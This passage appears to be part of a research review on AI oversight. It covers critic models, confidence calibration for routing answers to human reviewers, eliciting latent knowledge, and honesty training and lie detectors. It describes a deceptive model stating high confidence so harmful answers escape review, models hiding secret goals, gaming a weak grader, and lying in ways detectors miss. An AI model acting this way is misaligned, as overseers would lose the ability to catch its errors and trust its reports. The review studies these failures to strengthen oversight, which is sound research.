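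Training for critique still improves a model's critiques at a fixed level of capability. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's rate of catching inserted bugs. This is a rough extrapolation, and inserted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data. On naturally occurring bugs, one version of CriticGPT was less thorough than the standard ChatGPT, which had received more training. But it beat a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, both in how many bugs it found and in how many of its claims were true.

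Of the reward model comparisons, Liu and colleagues' controls best for capability, because every version in their table started from the same model. Critiques produced only a small gain. Filtered voting produced a larger one but took much more computation per judgment. On RewardBench, simple voting with 32 judgments also let their 27-billion-parameter model match one with 671 billion parameters, so voting can provide some of the gain that usually comes from a larger model.

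*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) offers the clearest evidence that critiques can add something beyond the critic's own ability. A weaker model wrote critiques for a stronger one, so the stronger model could not improve just by copying a better model. The critiques helped it revise its answers, and training on them improved its results on tests of instruction-following and graduate-level science. The method depended on discarding poor critiques, and it trained the stronger model directly on the rest, without a reward model.

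## Calibrated confidence as a guide to where people should check

Critics make flaws easier to find, but people still can't check every answer a model gives. If the model reliably estimated how likely each answer is to be right, reviewers could concentrate on the doubtful ones. This is the most direct way uncertainty estimation could be one of Shah and colleagues' "enablers". The approach worked in one careful study of fact-checking, but two later studies on more varied tasks found almost no gain. Part of the reason is that a model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without showing reviewers which answers to check.

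### Calibration and refinement

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

A model that always says 90% but is right only 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0.2.

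The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model states the same confidence q for a group of answers, and a share o of them are right. The average for the group is

o(1 − q)² + (1 − o)q² = (q − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term on the right is calibration, which is zero if the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. The second is refinement, which is low if the answers in the group are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. Averaging over the groups splits the whole score into the same two parts, and lower is better for both.

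Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that people can review 200 answers and will spot any error they review. If the model assigns 90% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers have no reason to pick one answer over another, so they catch about 20 errors. A second model, also perfectly calibrated, assigns 60% confidence to 200 answers (80 of them wrong) and 97.5% to the other 800 (20 of them wrong). Reviewing the 200 less confident answers catches 80 errors. The models' Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0675, and the difference comes entirely from refinement, which is how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

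AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, and the second has 0.83.

### When a review is worth its cost

If the number of reviews is fixed, only the ranking matters. The second model could say 98% on the doubtful answers and 99% on the others, and reviewers would still pick the same 200. Calibration becomes important when someone has to decide how many answers to review. If an error that gets through costs L and a review costs c, an answer should go to a person when

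(1 − q) · L > c

or equivalently when q is below 1 − c/L. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, people should review every answer with a confidence below 95%. The table applies this rule to the same 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated | Separates answers | Reviews | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on all | no | no | 0 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 90% on all | yes | no | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |
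| 98% on 200, 99% on 800 | no | yes | 0 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 60% on 200, 97.5% on 800 | yes | yes | 200 | 20 | $3,000 |

Calibration saves $5,000 without separation and $7,000 with it, so the two are complements here. Separation alone saves nothing because the overconfident model never sends an answer for review.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a person's verdict replaces the model's and is wrong with probability h, the condition becomes (1 − q − h) · L > c. A review then has no expected benefit when the person is no more reliable than the model, even if the model's confidence is low.

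### Early tests of self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened their calibration. Models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but making all their probabilities less extreme by the same factor largely fixed this on three tests. Such a correction adds no information about which answers are wrong.

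Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly, using 30 sampled answers to each trivia question to make the training labels. The largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On arithmetic, its predictions distinguished well between questions it would get right and wrong, with an AUROC of 0.93, but their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC to 0.99 and cut the Brier score to 0.042, so much of the improvement was probably in calibration. On a test of completing passages, the model trained only on trivia gave almost every question a low chance of being answered correctly, and its AUROC was 0.61.

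### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for right answers, which encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this by stating q = p, which leaves p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

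Some penalties for miscalibration lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which gives a reward of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares their method with others that get a confidence score from a model trained only to answer correctly. The last two columns show averages over six tasks not used in training.

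| Source of confidence | Calibration error, trained task | AUROC, trained task | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own statement | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probe on its activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model trained as a classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Statement after training with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

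The new reward improved both calibration and separation. Greater capability can't explain this on the trained task, where accuracy was 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% without it. The reward also had a much larger effect than instructions did. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In two other rows, the better-calibrated measure was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was fairly well calibrated on the trained task but barely separated them. The probability of the answer's words separated them best of all, despite being badly calibrated, so it would have been the better guide if people could review only a fixed number of answers.

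### How often current models guess

A model can also give a cruder signal by declining to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of this with factual questions on 42 topics. The company's October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

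Rates can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy matters here because a model could also lower its rate by refusing questions it would have got right. A model that knows more facts doesn't necessarily guess less. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest accuracy on the test, but neither was among the models with the lowest published rates (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

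The difference is large for anyone checking the answers. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and give no partial answers. The first, with a rate of 51%, gives 204 wrong answers, so about a quarter of its answers are wrong and nothing marks them. The second, with a rate of 4%, gives 16 wrong answers and leaves 384 questions for a person. But refusals reflect a single cut-off set by the developer's training, which may not suit how much wrong answers and refusals matter in a particular job. The test also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right from wrong among the answers a model does give.

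### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, and could save human effort by trusting a judge only when it is confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how confident is confident enough. A user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and supplies a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. The procedure then tests confidence thresholds from the highest downwards:

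1. Take the comparisons on which the judge's confidence reaches the threshold, and count how often it disagrees with people.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for luck in a small sample.
3. If the bound is within the target, try a lower threshold. If it isn't, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

For example, suppose the judge disagrees with people on 5 of the 100 comparisons above some threshold. The upper bound on its disagreement rate, set so that it is too low at most one time in ten, is about 9%, and the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge disagrees on 16 of 200, which is only 8%, but the bound is about 11%, so that threshold fails.

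In the full system, a cheap judge model evaluates each case first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger judge, and the system abstains if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low. To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues showed a judge examples of one person's past choices, repeated this for several people, and averaged the judge's predictions. This reduced GPT-4's calibration error on one dataset from 0.22 to 0.10 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

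In a test on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random divisions of the data, the system met the target in 90.8% of runs and judged 55.7% of the pairs. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered more pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of runs. Using the raw disagreement rate with GPT-4, without the upper bound, met the target in 47.5% of runs.

The guarantee covers average agreement with people on the cases the system accepts. If people tend to make the same mistake as the judge, the system can meet its target and still accept the mistake. The cases it declines are also harder for people. On a set of chatbot conversations, individual annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on the comparisons the system accepted and 82% of the time on those it declined. One person's verdict may therefore not be enough for the cases that reach a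 human.

### Combining human and AI ratings

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind directly tested routing to people. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the majority judgment, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict. Several people also rated each sentence without help, and the researchers took their majority vote.

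The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates the result a little, but the combination beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds.

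When people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and earlier participants could take part again. In a later round, routing to more experienced raters who didn't see this evidence gave 90.3% accuracy, and showing the evidence no longer helped.

Results on more varied tasks have been much weaker. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, long documents, factual claims and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%, and the best rule for routing questions between them reached 69.3%. The study was too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have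 added at most 8.9 points.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting with more room for improvement. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. People were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, and they often erred on different items. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. Yet across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, even the routing rule that did best on the test items averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

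The confidence scores did contain some information. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, and agreement among the human raters had an AUROC of 0.64. But routing requires knowing where the person is more likely to be right than the model, and low confidence often marks questions that are hard for both. Shi and colleagues also rescaled the confidence scores, which reduced the overall calibration error but did not necessarily make errors easier to identify.

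That is the closest these studies came to testing whether better calibration improves oversight, and the result is discouraging. Rescaling is a weak test, however, because it mostly leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Damani and colleagues' training also improved the ranking, but they did not measure whether it would help people catch more errors. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same number of checks on a model trained with the Brier penalty and on one trained without it.

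### Unfamiliar conditions and confident mistakes

A threshold chosen on one kind of case may be wrong for another. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error rose from 0.03 on the trained task to 0.21 on new ones. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. Their system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, while covering slightly fewer cases. But both sets of answers came from the same collection of conversations, so this was a much milder change than a new task.

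On the three deception datasets in Xu and colleagues' study, every measure of the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. These datasets were the closest to what safety reviewers most want to know, and confidence gave no guidance on which answers to check.

Even when routing works, reviewers never see the errors a model makes confidently. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, only about 111 of them on the 280 sentences sent to people. The rest, more than half, were on sentences where the rater's confidence was above the threshold.

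A developer can look for such errors by checking some confident answers at random, but will miss other errors as a result. In the earlier example with 200 reviews, a developer who moved 50 of them from the doubtful answers to the confident ones would miss about 20 errors and find one or two. But if the model were wrong on 12.5% of its confident answers instead of the 2.5% its confidence implied, those 50 checks would find about six errors and reveal that it was overconfident.

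### Reviewers who defer to the model

Routing sends people the cases where the model is least reliable, so it fails if they adopt the model's view. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on these cases. Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. Once raters had more practice, showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence, made them less accurate overall.

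Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

In a study by Shi and colleagues, people working without help were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Among people who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%, even though the interface hid Sonnet's ranking of them. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), so reporting only the average would have hidden the drop on items that Sonnet got wrong.

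### A model with reasons to misstate its confidence

All these methods assume that a model's errors are honest mistakes. A deceptive model could keep a harmful answer from being reviewed by stating high confidence in it. Suppose the second model in the earlier example added ten such answers and stated 97.5% confidence in each. The share of errors among its confident answers would rise only from 2.5% to 3.7%, which a calibration test could easily miss. Training with a Brier penalty might not prevent this if the model could distinguish the answers people were able to check from those they weren't. Research on honesty would need to establish whether training can make a model report what it believes.

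Confidence would be harder to misstate if it were measured without relying on the model's own statement, but the alternatives are weak so far. The probe in Damani and colleagues' experiment did little better than chance. Shi and colleagues tried probes and other methods that use a model's internals on a small Qwen model, and none consistently beat the better of the human alone and the model alone. Neither team tested deliberate deception, which might leave clearer traces than ordinary error, or none.

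Random checks don't depend on the model's self-reports, but they are inefficient at catching rare sabotage. Checking 50 of the 810 confident answers at random would find at least one of the ten harmful ones slightly less than half the time.

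## Honesty training and getting a model to report what it knows

Besides misreporting its confidence, a model may omit or contradict information it has that would change a person's decision. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, called the task of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Honesty training seems an obvious way to help. Developers train a model to tell the truth on questions that people can check, and hope that it will also tell the truth on the rest. Experiments since 2025 have found that honesty often carries over to new situations, but the researchers already knew the answers in all of them.

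### The vault and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI has a predictor that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looked fine.

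The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not predict what a tampered camera will show. ARC therefore considered adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge, such as when a much weaker AI operates the vault.

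The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. Let z be the predictor's internal picture of the situation, v everything a person can see (the footage and the list of actions), and q a question:

direct translator: answer = T(z, q)

human simulator: answer = H(v, q)

The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from v. Whenever people judge a situation correctly, T(z, q) = H(v, q), so the two reporters have the same training loss. They differ only when people would be fooled, such as when a thief has left a convincing fake. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

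Labelling mistakes make this worse. If the footage fools people in 1% of training cases, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches only 99%, so training favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues thought training could plausibly produce a translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on and the reporter only has to output it. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any method that could plausibly produce a human simulator, without claiming that it would. Experiments are needed to find out which reporter training produces in practice.

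### Two claims about honesty training

The claim that honesty training helps elicit latent knowledge could mean that the trained model is more likely to report what it knows when asked directly, or that its knowledge becomes easier to read from its activations.

To test the claim about direct questions, researchers could start with a model with hidden information that they already know. They would train one copy to answer honestly in unrelated situations, train another on the same amount of ordinary data, and ask both about the hidden information. To test the claim about activations, they would fit the same kind of probe to each copy using easy questions, then compare the two probes on hard ones. The hard questions should include some that people get wrong, because a probe, like a reporter, can learn to detect what people would believe.

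Several studies have run a close version of the experiment on direct questions. None of the honesty-training studies described here compared probes before and after training.

Research on reading knowledge from activations began without any honesty training. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted a probe that needed no labels. It assigned a probability p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training minimised

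(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. People don't supply the answers used in training, so the probe can't learn their mistakes from labels. However, whether most people believe a statement also tends to flip when the statement is negated, so a probe for human opinion could satisfy the formula just as well as a probe for truth.

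In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is encouraging for ARC's problem, which also requires generalizing from easy questions to hard ones, although the researchers had planted the errors. Probes for lying have been less reliable across datasets. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes five linear probes, each of which gave significantly inverted results on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

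### Separating honesty from accuracy

A test of honesty must credit a model for saying what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 examples around claims with known answers, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). They compared the truth, the model's answers to neutral questions, and its statements under pressure, for instance while playing a company's press officer. They treated consistent neutral answers as the model's belief.

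| Truth | Model's belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Above 5% | yes | yes |
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Below 5% | yes | no |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Below 5% | no | yes |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Above 5% | no | no |

A benchmark that only compares statements with the truth would penalise the honest mistake in the third row and reward the lie in the fourth.

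Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure (the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty). Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the pattern may not have lasted. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses a private set of examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% for honesty with its reasoning mode on, while its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% and the best model 96%. Some of this rise may come from the test itself, because the prompt writers looked for prompts that made particular older models lie, and developers can train on the public examples.

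A model can also score high without reporting what it knows. The score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model could reach 100% by refusing to answer. Scale Labs reports that evasive answers and cases without a clear belief make up about 25% to 35% of examples, depending on the model. The benchmark takes a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would count as honest.

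A follow-up question can help get a model to report what it knows. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its previous answer had been truthful, its reply matched their own classification of that answer in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers.

### Training a model to admit what it did

In November 2025, Anthropic published tests of honesty training in five settings where models say things they seem to believe are false. In three of the settings, researchers had trained the models to lie about particular facts. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the work, reports that general honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Training only on honest self-reports, in conversations unrelated to the tests, raised it to 52%. Honesty therefore carried over to lies that the training had not covered.

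Anthropic's researchers also tried to create a separate section of the output in which the model would always be honest, even if its ordinary answers were not. This did no better than training the ordinary answers to be honest. Models told the same lies in the separate section as they did elsewhere.

It is less certain that all such models were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) argues that this makes many earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. A post about the paper reports only limited evidence that models in most of seven openly available families trained this way held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. If honesty training changes what such a model says, it may be restoring an old belief rather than revealing a hidden one.

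In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) avoided this problem by putting the hidden information in the prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each used in two conversations. The model answered correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained the model on both its first answer and its follow-up reply, so it learned to make false statements sometimes as well as to admit them.

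They tested the trained model on four long tasks in which the prompt gave it a goal and told it to keep that goal secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference while secretly using only American Airlines, even when that cost far more. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases when it had no hidden objective. Depending on the task, further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details from the trained model, compared with none from the original.

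Going from admitting wrong trivia answers to confessing a secret goal is a large jump, but reduced obedience may partly explain it. Confessing meant disobeying the prompt, and after the training, the model followed the developer's instructions over the user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. That drop seems too small to explain a change from never confessing to nearly always confessing. Li and colleagues still recommend repeating the test in a setting where honesty doesn't require disobedience.

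A simpler method worked on Claude Sonnet 4 without any honesty training. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret objective is" led it to reveal every detail of its secret goal. But the method worked less well when the prompt supplied an innocent cover story. The share of true details then fell by 40 to 48 percentage points in three of the four tasks, whereas the honesty-trained GPT-4.1 was unaffected in three of four. Claude was also more open to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show how well the simpler method would work on GPT-4.1.

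### When the training carries over

Li and colleagues changed the training data to find out why the method had worked. In one version, they inserted the false answers into the conversation and trained the model only to admit them. Most of the benefit disappeared, and the interrogator recovered no details of any secret goal. The original GPT-4.1 was already right about 99% of the time when asked whether such answers were true, so there was almost no dishonesty to correct. When they trained the model only to give false answers, that figure fell to 72%. Honesty training may need to include some dishonesty before it changes behaviour elsewhere.

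Whether honesty training gets a model to report what it knows is not settled. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that honesty training generalises better when it uses false answers that the model did not produce itself. They also found that the original method leads the model to make more factual mistakes on questions similar to those it was trained on.

Another experiment used very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, so the truth and the model's belief differed. The model learned from one dataset to call that answer false, which is correct, and from the other to call it true, which matched its belief. Training on the correct labels mostly eliminated the carry-over to secret goals, while training on the labels that matched the model's belief preserved much of it.

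In the vault example, when footage fools the people who label the training data, their labels contradict what the predictor represents. ARC worried that such labels would favour the human simulator. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that they could also weaken honesty in general, because the model would learn to contradict its own beliefs. In that experiment, though, the labels were right and the model was wrong. Nobody has tested the reverse, which is the situation in the vault.

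In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking write a separate report on its own conduct, called a confession, after some of its answers during ordinary reinforcement learning. Another model scored the report's accuracy. The researchers then tested the model in unfamiliar situations that tend to produce bad behaviour, such as making up facts or deliberately underperforming. Confessions improved slightly, so the training carried over, though there may have been little dishonesty to correct.

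But the model was already good at confessing before the training. The researchers examined its incorrect confessions from before and after training and found none in which it had intentionally left something out. The improvement may therefore reflect more thorough reports rather than more honest ones. It could also reflect a greater readiness to confess, since false confessions rose slightly in some tests.

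A more telling experiment used a task with a weak grader. The model had to put a set number of words on each line, and it learned to trick the grader into accepting wrong counts. As it did, the rate at which it confessed to breaking the rule rose to nearly 100%. Rewarding the confession separately from the answer seems to have kept the confession honest even as the answer became less honest. The same task was not run without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the honesty came from that training.

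### A failure to carry over

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied in a conversation. The lies included false statements under pressure, pretended inability, flattery of the user's opinions and invented reasons for an answer. On the kinds of lie included in the training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on a wider mixture of lies did not eliminate this difference.

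The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each situation. For example, a detector trained on models that denied being able to do one task also recognised models that deliberately played chess badly, but a detector trained on factual lies did not recognise lies told while playing a role.

Li and colleagues' training may have carried over when this training didn't because the models were different, and GPT-4.1 was probably more capable. The information was also easier to report, since a model can repeat a secret goal written in its prompt if it is willing to. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, a star beside a wrong option influenced the model's choice, but the model gave some other reason for it and may not have been able to tell that the star mattered. Honesty training can make a model more willing to report what it knows, but it can't by itself give the model access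 to the causes of its own behaviour.

Another possible reason is the labels, about a quarter of which changed after a more careful review by GPT-5. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that asking a model whether it just lied has many of the same problems as trying to detect deception from its internals. Both require examples in which researchers can be confident that the model was deceptive. If some of the "lies" in the training data were reflexes or changes of belief, the detectors learned partly from wrong labels, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that labels at odds with a model's beliefs do the most damage.

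Larger models may need less of this training. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the same task. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. This result is useful to an auditor but weakens the case that self-report gives special access to what the model knows, since an outside reader of the transcript can answer the same question.

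### Secrets in the activations

If a model won't answer directly, its activations may still contain the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender. Another followed instructions written in a code and refused to reveal them. A third hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. A smaller model then had to guess each secret.

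The study compares ways of extracting the same knowledge from a model. Writing the start of the model's answer, or having the model write the user's next message, revealed the gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time but mostly failed on the secret word. For the gender and the instructions, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved on using the model's answers alone, but by less. None of these models received honesty training, so the study doesn't test whether honesty carries over.

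White-box tools were at a further disadvantage when the auditor asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations often don't contain it. Honesty training could make knowledge easier to read, because a model has to retrieve the information to answer, and more of it should then appear in the activations. But the model would usually state the information too, which would leave the tool little to add, much as faithful explanations did in Pando.

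A planted secret can also be too easy to read. In an earlier version of the experiment, white-box tools found the secret word unrealistically easily because training on a narrow dataset had left strong traces throughout the activations. This advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Any test of whether honesty training makes activations more readable would need the same precaution, since the training could leave traces that help a probe without revealing more of what the model knows.

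### Training a model against its own beliefs

If training a model to be honest in one setting improves its honesty elsewhere, training it to say false things might also do wider damage. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. A mild error might be that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and an extreme one that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

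None of the training answers was harmful, but the model became broadly misaligned, while its general abilities changed little. About 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and more than 60% were after training on the most extreme ones. In all four subjects, the less the original model had believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions.

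Extreme answers are also stranger than mild ones, so the model may have learned to imitate a joker or a saboteur, whatever it believed. A second experiment partly controlled for this by teaching each false fact in two ways. The researchers collected one set of answers from a model told to assert the fact without admitting it was false, and another from a model given a description of a world where the fact was true. They removed both prompts before training. For 11 of 12 facts, the answers from the described world caused less misalignment. Among models trained on the other set, misalignment correlated at 0.96 with how strongly a probe still ranked the truth above the falsehood, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. However, the two sets of answers were worded differently, so belief may not be the only cause.

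This study also comes closest to testing the claim about activations, though it trained models on wrong answers rather than training them to be honest. After this training, a truthfulness probe was worse at telling the wrong answers from true ones, and it got worse as the answers became more extreme. Yet the model still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Training a model to say false things can apparently make its knowledge harder for a probe to detect without removing it, but this doesn't show that honesty training would make the knowledge easier to detect. In the experiment with graded answers, the most misaligned models were those in which the probe separated truth from falsehood least, while in the experiment with single facts they were those in which it separated them most. The degree of separation therefore can't mean the same thing about belief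 in both experiments.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a contrary result from training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. Training on true and false reasoning usually had nearly identical effects on later behaviour. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew made them only slightly more dishonest on unrelated subjects. The two studies may be compatible, because the mildest errors in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' mathematics data also did little damage. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a model can give more malicious answers without telling more lies.

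### Lie detectors as part of training

Besides using a lie detector to question a finished model, a developer could use it during training to flag lies and reduce the model's reward for them. The model may then become honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose an undetected lie earns one point more than an honest answer, and a detected lie earns four points less. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns on average

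(1 − t) − 4t = 1 − 5t

more than honesty, so lying pays only when t is below 20%. A detector that catches 90% of lies overall makes lying a poor strategy on average. But if it catches only 10% of one particular kind, that kind still earns half a point more than honesty, and training will encourage it. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors had this weakness, since they worked well on familiar lies and poorly on new ones.

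Cundy and Gleave found in *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) that training with a lie detector reduced deception when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, when the model learned from existing answers rather than ones it generated during training, and when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. The last two conditions presumably give the model fewer chances to discover which lies escape detection. Without such conditions, the training can produce a model that lies in ways the detector misses. If a developer then checked the model with the same detector, the results would look reassuring whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade detection.

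Steering a finished model towards honesty can also backfire. In AuditBench, honesty steering lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have. Steering differs from honesty training, but the result shows why confessions should be checked for accuracy before they are counted. Li and colleagues checked this and found that their model rarely made false confessions.

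### When nobody can check the answer

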